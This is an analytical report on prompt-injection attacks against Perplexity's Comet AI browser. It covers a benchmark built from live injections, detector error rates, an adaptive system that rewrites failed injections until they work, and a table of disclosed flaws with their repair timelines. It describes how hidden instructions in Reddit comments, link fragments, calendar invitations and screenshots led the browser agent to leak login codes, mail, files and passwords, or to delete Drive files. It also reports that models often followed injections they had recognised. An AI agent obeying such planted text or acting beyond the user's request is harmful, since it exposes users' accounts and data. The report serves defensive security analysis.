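BrowseSafe used attacks that its researchers had written. BrowseSafe++, by Chen and colleagues, mostly used injections that a working browser agent had encountered on live websites between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the collected pages. The rest came from a daily sample of pages that matched any of 25 suspicious text patterns.

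| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Collect flagged and matching pages | 1,152,315 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Keep pages that language models judge to contain an injection | 58,036 |
| Replace private details and remove pages where this fails | 48,092 |
| Check that the injection survives in four forms of the page | 33,561 |
| Make final quality checks | 32,187 |

Most of the filtering happened in the third step, where GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice. The team kept a page if at least four of the six votes found an injection. The later steps removed pages that were unsuitable for the benchmark, so removal at those steps is weak evidence of whether a page's attack was real.

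The models could judge only the text, so they may have mistaken some harmless pages for attacks. An article that quotes an injection as an example, or a shared document of chatbot prompts, can look much like a real attack. Requiring four votes out of six makes such errors less likely, but the three models may share weaknesses.

The team paired each page with a copy that lacks the injection. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, including 6,488 based on the older BrowseSafe attacks. The team sometimes moved an injection to another part of the page because of its checks, so the benchmark is not an exact record of where attackers put their text.

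Chen and colleagues refer only to "a deployed browser agent". Comet is the obvious candidate because Perplexity makes it, but they never name it.

The 58,036 pages are evidence of attempted attacks but not of harm to users. The paper does not report whether the agent followed any of the instructions when it first read them. Many of the instructions were not meant to steal anything. Of the 38,675 attacked pages in the benchmark, 6,887 contained instructions meant to exfiltrate data, 12,995 contained instructions meant to disrupt the user's task, and 16,707 contained instructions meant to cause some other unauthorised action.

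### The detectors trained on pairs

Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train two new detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. Each has 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with BrowseSafe's 30 billion.

Training on pairs addresses a common problem. If the attacked pages in a training set are mostly forum threads and the clean ones are mostly news articles, a detector may learn to recognise forums. The two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, so the detector has to learn from that. Training minimises this quantity:

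L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy and f is the detector's score, which should be high for attacks. The first part uses binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard penalty that grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. The second part penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than its clean copy by a margin m. The function softplus(z) equals ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is well below zero. λ sets the weight of the second part.

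For the text detector, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75. If the attacked page scores 2.0 and its copy scores 1.8, the difference of 0.2 is smaller than m, and the second part is softplus(0.3), or 0.85 before weighting. If the copy scores −1.0 instead, the second part falls to softplus(−2.5), or 0.08.

The test used 9,175 pairs. It had equal numbers of clean and attacked pages, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages the detector passed. The text detector's accuracy on HTML was 98.30 per cent and it passed 98.65 per cent of clean pages, which implies a recall of 97.95 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures in the last column.

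| Form of the page | F1 score (out of 100) | False-positive rate | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.29 | 1.35% | 97.95% |
| Markdown | 93.26 | 7.40% | 93.82% |
| Accessibility tree | 92.98 | 5.77% | 91.89% |
| Screenshot | 93.32 | 6.08% | 92.80% |

The HTML result is the best, but the others may be more relevant to Comet, which gives its model lightly formatted text or an accessibility-tree outline. If the detector checks the page in one of those forms, it will raise four to six times as many false alarms as on HTML. The screenshot result is an advance on BrowseSafe, which could not check images, but the paper has no separate result for text as faint as Brave's.

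General-purpose models did worse on text. The best of them by F1 score, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scores of about 91 and wrongly flagged around 14 per cent of clean pages. The comparison favours the new detectors, because they were trained on pages made by the same process as the test pages, while the general models had only a written prompt. Chen and colleagues do not report how the original BrowseSafe detector performs on the new pages, so the rise from 90.4 to 98.29 is not a measured improvement.

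Attacks also change over time. The team grouped the live injections by type, placement and goal, and found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. The paper suggests using the injections' dates to test detectors on attacks that appeared after the detectors were trained, but it does not report such a test.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

In Chen and colleagues' test of fifteen models, 74 per cent of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged when asked only to classify the page. A separate detector therefore matters more than it would if the assistant's own model ignored every attack it could recognise.

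Among recent models, GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.59 per cent of pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 15.83 per cent. The test counted partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that the injection asked for, as following it. It also told the models not to pause for confirmation. In a browser that asks the user first, a smaller share of attacks would therefore probably cause real damage.

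### What the error rates mean for a million pages

Half of the pages in the test contained attacks, far more than anyone meets in ordinary browsing. The calculation uses the text detector's results on HTML and assumes that 1 page in 1,000 is hostile, since nobody has measured the true share.

1. A million pages include 1,000 hostile pages and 999,000 harmless ones.
2. With a recall of 97.95 per cent, the detector catches about 980 of the hostile pages and misses about 20.
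3. With a false-positive rate of 1.35 per cent, it also flags about 13,490 harmless pages.
4. It therefore raises about 14,470 alarms, of which 980 are correct. That is roughly 1 in 15.

The detector wrongly flags a small share of harmless pages, but harmless pages are so common that these false alarms outnumber the attacks. If 1 page in 100 were hostile, about 42 per cent of its alarms would be correct, even with its error rates unchanged.

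Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the detector flags a page. Chen and colleagues report results for a second, stricter threshold. If 1 page in 1,000 is hostile, as before, the results per million pages would be as follows.

| Form and threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML, standard | 20 | 13,490 | 6.8% |
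| HTML, stricter | 28 | 8,290 | 10.5% |
| Markdown, standard | 62 | 73,930 | 1.3% |
| Markdown, stricter | 165 | 8,790 | 8.7% |

For HTML, the stricter threshold costs little. For Markdown, it removes most of the false alarms but misses more than twice as many attacks.

False alarms matter more for an assistant than for a person who can click past a warning, because the system withholds the flagged page and the assistant may be unable to finish its task. Zhang and colleagues note that a complex task can require dozens or hundreds of tool calls. If a task involves 50 harmless pages and the detector's errors are independent, a 1.35 per cent false-positive rate means about an even chance of at least one false alarm.

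The collection of live pages suggests that this happens in practice. The working agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. Even if all the duplicates the team removed came from that group, about 544,000 remained, and the language models found an injection on at most 58,036 of them, so they rejected at least 89 per cent of the classifier's alarms. Some of the rejected pages may have contained real attacks, and Perplexity may have deliberately made the classifier sensitive. The paper does not identify this classifier as BrowseSafe.

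### Attacks revised after each failure

A benchmark tests each injection as written, but an attacker can revise one that fails. Guardio had shown this in March 2026 with its refund scam, the fourth version of which worked on Comet. Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale with a system called BrowseSafe-Adapt.

1. The system sets up a closed test environment with a web page, a user's task, and invented files and messages. It also fixes in advance what counts as a successful attack.
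2. It inserts an injection from the benchmark, unchanged, and runs the assistant.
3. If the attack fails, one language model examines what the assistant did and suggests why.
4. Another model uses this to rewrite the injection or move it elsewhere on the page. It can't change the user's task or the rest of the page.
5. The system resets the environment and tries again, up to a total of 64 attempts.

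The team ran this on 1,024 tasks for each of seven models. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something in the environment, such as a file or a message. The other attacks only had to alter the assistant's answer.

| Model | Success with unchanged injection | Success after revision | Success after revision, changes to the environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
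| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The low rates in the second column are reassuring about most of the injections now on the web, which seem to be crude, but they are little guide to how the models would handle a determined attacker. GPT-5.5 had the best result against unchanged injections, but revised ones succeeded on nearly two-thirds of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted revised injections much better than the other models, especially when the attack had to change something.

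The increase could come from revising the injection or from making more attempts. The unchanged injection got one attempt and the revised versions got up to 63 more, so some attacks may have succeeded through repetition alone. The paper does not report how the original text performs over 64 attempts. The distinction hardly matters to a potential victim, because an attacker can do both. But the attacker needs a private copy of the assistant to practise on and some way to see how it reacts, as Guardio had with Comet.

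### The same test with the detector switched on

Chen and colleagues repeated the adaptive test on one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with their text detector checking the Markdown form of each page. If the detector flagged a page, the assistant received a notice that the page had been blocked and went on with the task.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
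| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Attack changes the environment within 64 attempts | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Assistant completes its task on a clean page | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53 per cent of the pages with the original injections, but it lowered the attacker's success rate after 64 attempts by only about a tenth. Of the 862 attacks that succeeded, 848 used pages that the detector had passed. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker's goal was only to disrupt the task.

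The detector slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from 9.73 to 16.98, counting each failure as 64 attempts. More attempts also make more noise, which, according to Zenity Labs, can give an attacker away. The detector makes more of a difference against an attacker who gets only a few tries.

The detector also flagged 6.93 per cent of clean pages and reduced the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed. Users would have trouble noticing a successful attack, because the assistant still completed their task in 182 of the 194 cases where an attack changed something despite the detector.

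The gap between 98.29 and 84.18 is the paper's most useful result for judging Perplexity's defence, although the two figures measure different things and the detector checked HTML in one test and Markdown in the other. The detector had excellent scores on known attacks but offered limited protection against an attacker who could adapt. Perplexity therefore has to rely heavily on permission limits and confirmation prompts.

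### Why these results do not measure Comet

Lasso tested the published detector without an assistant, and Chen and colleagues tested their detector with one model in an environment they had built. Comet's other defences, including blocks on certain addresses and confirmation prompts, could make attacks less successful than in the laboratory, but its work with real accounts, connectors and long tasks could make them more successful or more harmful. Lasso and Underhill say that Comet uses BrowseSafe, but neither gives the version or the threshold, and the newer paper does not say whether Comet uses the detectors it describes.

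No independent team appears to have published a test of Comet as shipped, which would run a fixed set of attacks many times on a version identified by date, with its normal defences on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented third-party testing of Comet. Trail of Bits published its account of the April 2025 audit in the same month as the index, which partly fills that gap, but the account gives no success rates and covers a pre-launch version.

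Researchers at the University of Washington examined Comet in their study of seven AI browsers. They found that it had the right conditions for an attack that bypasses the same-origin policy, although they demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT Atlas. They studied what an attack could reach, not how often the assistant follows injected instructions.

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* describes a program that could help answer that second question. It automatically generates injections and tries them on an assistant in a live browser rather than in an artificial laboratory setting. For now, the clearest independent figure for Comet comes from LayerX's phishing test, which did not involve injected instructions.

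## How the cases compare and where the parties disagree on severity

Perplexity often changed its first verdict on a report. Perplexity, or Bugcrowd on its behalf, rejected three of the reports below as "not applicable", but Perplexity later treated all three flaws as worth fixing. In the table, "none recorded" means no public account mentions a verdict.

| Disclosure | Placement | What the user did | What the attack reached | Way out | First verdict | Later verdict | Last known state of the fix |
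|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch audit, Trail of Bits | Hostile web page | Asked for a summary | Gmail messages | Web address | Not applicable to a commissioned test | Perplexity says it closed the gaps | No published retest |
| Login code, Chaikin and Sahib | Reddit comment | Asked for a summary | Email address and login code | Public reply | Accepted | "Fixed" | Brave found it incomplete; a later remark by Sahib suggests a repair |
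| Fake shop and PromptFix, Guardio | Shop page; hidden text on a medical page | Asked Comet to buy a watch or handle a message | Saved card; file download | Checkout form; none needed | None recorded | None recorded | Unknown |
| CometJacking, LayerX | Link | Clicked on it | Mail and calendar data | Encoded request to a server | Not applicable | Patched, according to Perplexity | No published retest |
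| HashJack, Cato | Link fragment | Opened the link and asked a question | Data from the open page | Web address | Not applicable | Critical | Final fix in November 2025; no published retest |
| False upgrade notice, ActiveFence | Web page, then Google Doc | Asked for a summary | The assistant's own panel | Payment form the user fills in | Not applicable | Higher severity | Repair under way in October 2025; no confirmation |
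| Screenshot, Chaikin and Sahib | Faint text in an image | Took a screenshot and asked about it | Email address | Web address | None recorded | None recorded | Unknown |
| Local files, Zenity Labs | Calendar invitation | Asked Comet to accept it | Files on the disk | Web address | Unpublished rating | Critical | Confirmed in February 2026, but Zenity later found another bypass |
| Password vault, Zenity Labs | Calendar invitation | Asked Comet to handle it | 1Password logins and account | Web address | Accepted | None recorded | Partly dependent on optional settings |
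| File deletion, Straiker | Email | Asked Comet to tidy up | Google Drive files | None needed | None recorded | None recorded | Unknown |
| Refund scam, Guardio | Fake login page | Asked for a refund | Login details | Login form | None recorded | None recorded | Unknown |

The table omits the PC takeovers that Zenity presented in August 2026, because public accounts don't link Perplexity's responses to individual flaws. The fake shop and the refund scam contained no injected instructions, so a fix for prompt injection would not have stopped them.

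### How long the repairs took

Seven of the disclosures have a dated report to Perplexity. The last three columns count days from that report.

| Disclosure | Reported | First dated response | Fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | 25 July 2025 | 2 | 19, but incomplete | 26 |
| HashJack | 30 July 2025 | 20 | 111 | 118 |
| CometJacking | 27 August 2025 | No date | 41 at most | 40 at most |
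| False upgrade notice | 16 September 2025 | 9 | No date | 20 |
| Screenshot | 1 October 2025 | None recorded | None recorded | 20 |
| Local files | 22 October 2025 | 30 | 114 | 132 |
| Password vault | 3 November 2025 | 31 | 102 at most | 120 |

Two of the CometJacking figures are upper limits. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, shows that the attack was public by 6 October. Perrigo reported the next day that Perplexity claimed to have patched the flaw. LayerX does not date the rejection, and PPC Land's timeline lists the report and the reply in a single entry.

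The 30-day count for the local-file flaw ends on the date Bugcrowd changed its severity to critical. Zenity Labs does not give the earlier rating or say when it was assigned. Perplexity issued its first fix for that flaw after 93 days, and the researchers found a way around it four days later. The quick patch for the login-code attack was also incomplete.

Brave and ActiveFence each published a flaw after 20 days with no fix on record. Zenity Labs waited until it had confirmed the fix for the local-file flaw, then announced both of its findings on 3 March 2026, 120 days after reporting the vault attack.

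### Arguments for a low rating

The case for rating the injection flaws as low severity relies on Perplexity's statements about particular reports and on the limits of the researchers' evidence. Perplexity has not published a full argument that the flaws were minor.

No public account confirms that anyone has used these attacks to steal from a real Comet user. Perplexity said in November 2025 that it was not aware of any attacks aimed at Comet users, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. The lack of confirmed attacks is a good reason not to describe the flaws as widely exploited. It has less bearing on their severity, which is normally rated by what a flaw would let an attacker do, whether or not anyone has done it.

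A successful theft could also be hard to notice, because in five of the cases the attack sent the data out inside a web address, which looks like ordinary browsing. Perplexity has not published the results of any search of its records for such thefts.

Another argument for lower severity is that every attack needed the user to do something. The table supports this, but the actions varied a lot. The screenshot attack needed the user to screenshot a particular image and ask about it, which reduces the number of likely victims. Summarising a Reddit thread or accepting a meeting is routine, so needing the user to do so hardly lowers the severity of the login-code or calendar attacks.

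The attacks also sometimes failed. ActiveFence reported many refusals, and Guardio's fake shop did not always get paid. The table omits success rates because none of the researchers published them. This leaves a gap in the case against Perplexity, because a flaw that works once in a hundred attempts is less dangerous to any one user than one that works every time.

Most of the reporters had something to gain. Brave makes a competing browser, and Guardio, LayerX, Cato, ActiveFence, Zenity and Straiker sell security products or services. LayerX follows its account of CometJacking with advice to evaluate tools that detect malicious prompts. These interests are a reason to distrust the more dramatic language and any claim that nobody else has checked, such as LayerX's statement that a link could take all of a user's messages. They do not discredit the main findings. Trail of Bits, which worked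 for Perplexity, extracted Gmail messages five times, and HashJack and the local-file attack both eventually received a critical rating. Perplexity also has a commercial interest in calling its browser safe.

### Arguments for a high rating

Chaikin and Sahib stress that the assistant can reach every site where the user is logged in, whereas a conventional flaw in one website usually exposes only that website. The attacks in the table support much of this argument, since they reached mail, a Perplexity account, a password vault and the user's disk. But no researcher showed a theft from a real bank, and Comet's code blocks the assistant from some places. The phrase "every account" describes what the design allows, though each demonstration reached only one or two places.

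The second argument concerns repetition, and it largely answers the point about inconsistent success. An attacker can repeat an attempt in two ways.

An attacker can practise in private until a version works, as Zenity Labs did with its calendar invitations. If each new version has a 5 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and a version that works once may still fail on the victim.

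An attacker can also reach many people at once. If 1,000 Comet users summarise a thread containing a hostile comment and the attack works on 2 per cent of them, 20 people lose their login codes. Each user's risk is small, but the attacker has to write only one comment. This works best when the hostile text is posted publicly. A calendar invitation or shared document has to reach each victim separately, although sending more of them takes little effort.

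ActiveFence makes the third argument, that these attacks have "a lower bar of entry" because they need persuasive language instead of low-level programming. The cases in the table support this only partly. Anyone can post a Reddit comment or turn text white in a document, but Trail of Bits needed a server that redirected the assistant to Gmail, and Zenity Labs extracted Comet's standing instructions and imitated its internal formats. Some of these attacks took skill to invent but take little skill to copy, so publishing them before a complete fix is riskier than publishing an attack that each criminal would have to rebuild.

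The arguments support a high rating for the attacks that followed from a routine request and took mail, login codes, files or passwords. CometJacking deserves the same rating if it worked as LayerX described. The screenshot attack, as demonstrated, deserves a lower rating because it required an unusual request and obtained only an email address. The false upgrade notice also did less direct damage, since the user still had to enter a card number.

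### Do bug-bounty categories fit?

Perplexity handled a conventional flaw in Comet very differently. Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) describes a security company's attack, which began with cross-site scripting.

1. Comet's extension accepted messages from any website whose address ended in "perplexity.ai".
2. The researchers found one such site where a crafted logout link could run an attacker's script.
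3. That script told the extension to open Gmail and return the contents of the page. It could also start the assistant and direct it to act on any site.

The demonstration read the user's Gmail and changed their Perplexity username. The attack used no instructions injected into a page, but it reached much the same accounts as the Reddit attack. Hacktron reported the flaw on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity patched it within a day and paid $6,000. Also on 19 August, Bugcrowd closed the HashJack case because it could not identify a security impact.

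Other differences between the two cases make the contrast harder to interpret. Hacktron emailed Perplexity's security team and contacted its head directly, whereas Cato reported HashJack through Bugcrowd. Cato's first report may also have shown less harm. Still, Hacktron could point to a faulty link and a list of websites that the extension trusted too readily, so an engineer knew what to change.

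Bugcrowd (2023) announced the first categories for language model flaws in its rating system in December 2023, 20 months before the HashJack verdict. One of the listed changes covers prompts that crash an application or make it unusable, with a severity that varies from case to case. The categories therefore did not settle how much harm a particular injection does.

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its security impact and assesses problems with a model's content separately. Under this rule, HashJack's false drug dose might count as a content problem, while its transfer of data to an attacker would count as a security flaw. The rule fits most of the cases in the table well, but it fits the false upgrade notice less well. In that case the assistant only displayed text, but the text imitated the product's own billing message.

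OpenAI has a separate Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific risks, including problems that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme covers prompt injection when text from a third party can "reliably" hijack a user's agent. The Comet reports, as published, would have difficulty meeting that requirement because none of them gives a success rate. Reporters could fix this by running the same attack, say, 20 times and stating how many attempts succeeded.

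It is unclear which flaws Perplexity's programme covered. The company's help page, *Where do I report security issues?*, directs people to its Security Center or its Vulnerability Disclosure Program without listing which flaws qualify. The MIT AI Agent Index confirms only that a programme exists. Outsiders can therefore judge whether a "not applicable" verdict was sensible, but not whether it followed the programme's rules.

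The injection flaws also appear to have no identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue that companies use to track known flaws and check whether they have installed the fixes. A flaw in another Perplexity product does have one. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50708* (2025), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an information leak through a token in the address of a shared chat and rates its severity 7.5, or high.

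A catalogue entry works best for a flaw that affects certain versions of a program and that a later version fixes. An entry would have suited HashJack, because Cato tested one version and news coverage named a fixed one. It would not have suited the login-code attack, because Perplexity can change the model on its servers without changing the browser's version number. The lack of identifiers is therefore weak evidence that the flaws were minor, but it leaves companies whose staff use Comet without a standard list of what to check.

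### SquareX and the hidden interface

Perplexity's sharpest public dispute was over a flaw that did not involve prompt injection. In November 2025 SquareX, which sells browser security software, reported that one of Comet's built-in extensions could run programs on the user's computer through an interface based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* uses ransomware to demonstrate the danger.

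1. The researchers installed a malicious extension by hand, under the identity of Comet's own analytics extension.
2. It inserted a script into a page on Perplexity's website.
3. The script passed a command to the extension that controls the assistant's actions.
4. That extension used the MCP interface to run the ransomware.

Perplexity called the report "entirely false" in a statement to TechRadar (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*). It objected that a person had to turn on developer mode and load the malware, and that Comet asks for consent when a user sets up a local tool and again when the tool runs a command. It also said SquareX had sent only a link to a Google Doc that its staff could not open, and had ignored their request for access.

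SquareX replied that the malicious extension was just one way to show what the interface could do. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* quotes SquareX's head of research, Nishant Sharma, as saying that his team saw no request for consent and did not have to install a local tool. He added that outside researchers had repeated the attack. SquareX says it reported the flaw on 4 November and heard nothing before it published on 19 November.

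Perplexity then disabled the interface in an unannounced update, and later confirmed the change. It said it did this out of an "abundance of caution" because the publicity would encourage other people to try attacks.

Perplexity was right that the demonstration was far from a realistic attack. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security also said it had to clear "a significant bar", according to Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*. But SquareX reasonably raised a broader concern, that a script running on one of Perplexity's websites could reach the interface without a malicious extension. Hacktron had found a way to run such a script three months earlier, but it tried and failed to turn its flaw into control of the computer, so nobody has shown the two working together. SquareX's research still led Perplexity to switch off the feature, so "fake" is a poor description of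 it. The dispute over consent remains open because the public has only each company's word.

The disagreement was easy to act on because Perplexity could disable the interface. After it did, SquareX's demonstration returned a message that local MCP was not enabled, and an attacker could not change that by writing different text.

### Fixing a demonstration and removing the class

A fix for prompt injection can be narrow. If Perplexity trains the model to refuse the text in Brave's Reddit comment, it stops only that demonstration. If it removes the fragment (the part after the "#") from every web address before the assistant sees it, it stops any instructions hidden there, but not those in Reddit comments. If it blocks access to local files in code, it protects those files from instructions placed anywhere, including places researchers have not thought of yet. Even with all three changes,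 the assistant may still follow instructions planted by strangers.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argues that nobody can currently eliminate prompt injection as a class. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025), he used CometJacking as an example of why AI systems are not ready to be personal assistants. He reasons that language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data and that the number of possible injections is infinite, so blocking known ones leaves others. He expects a solution to require "some new fundamental science of LLMs".

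The argument fits the Reddit and calendar attacks better than CometJacking, which ordinary code could stop. In those two attacks, the assistant has to read a stranger's text to do its job, so the browser cannot simply keep that text from the model.

People who favour layered defences can best reply that a browser can be safer even if its model never learns to tell commands from data. Schneier's claim is about what a model can recognise, but a block in code, such as the one on local files that Zenity Labs praised, doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

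This reply is convincing for access that the assistant seldom needs, such as access to local files or a password vault. It is weaker for reading email and opening web pages. Those abilities are much of what Comet is for, and they are enough for an attacker to steal data. Confirmation prompts and detectors can reduce that risk but not remove it.

Readers of Schneier's post disagreed about whether that is good enough. Clive Robinson argued that only complete segregation would work and that it would make the tool useless. Keith Douglas pointed out that a perfect scanner for software flaws is also impossible, yet people accept imperfect ones. Hacker News participants had already objected to a similar argument from Sahib, saying that attackers choose the input.

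Schneier is probably right about current models, but the layered approach is still the better guide to what a browser maker should do now. Under that approach, severity depends partly on permissions, so Perplexity could reduce the harm from undiscovered flaws by giving the assistant less access by default.
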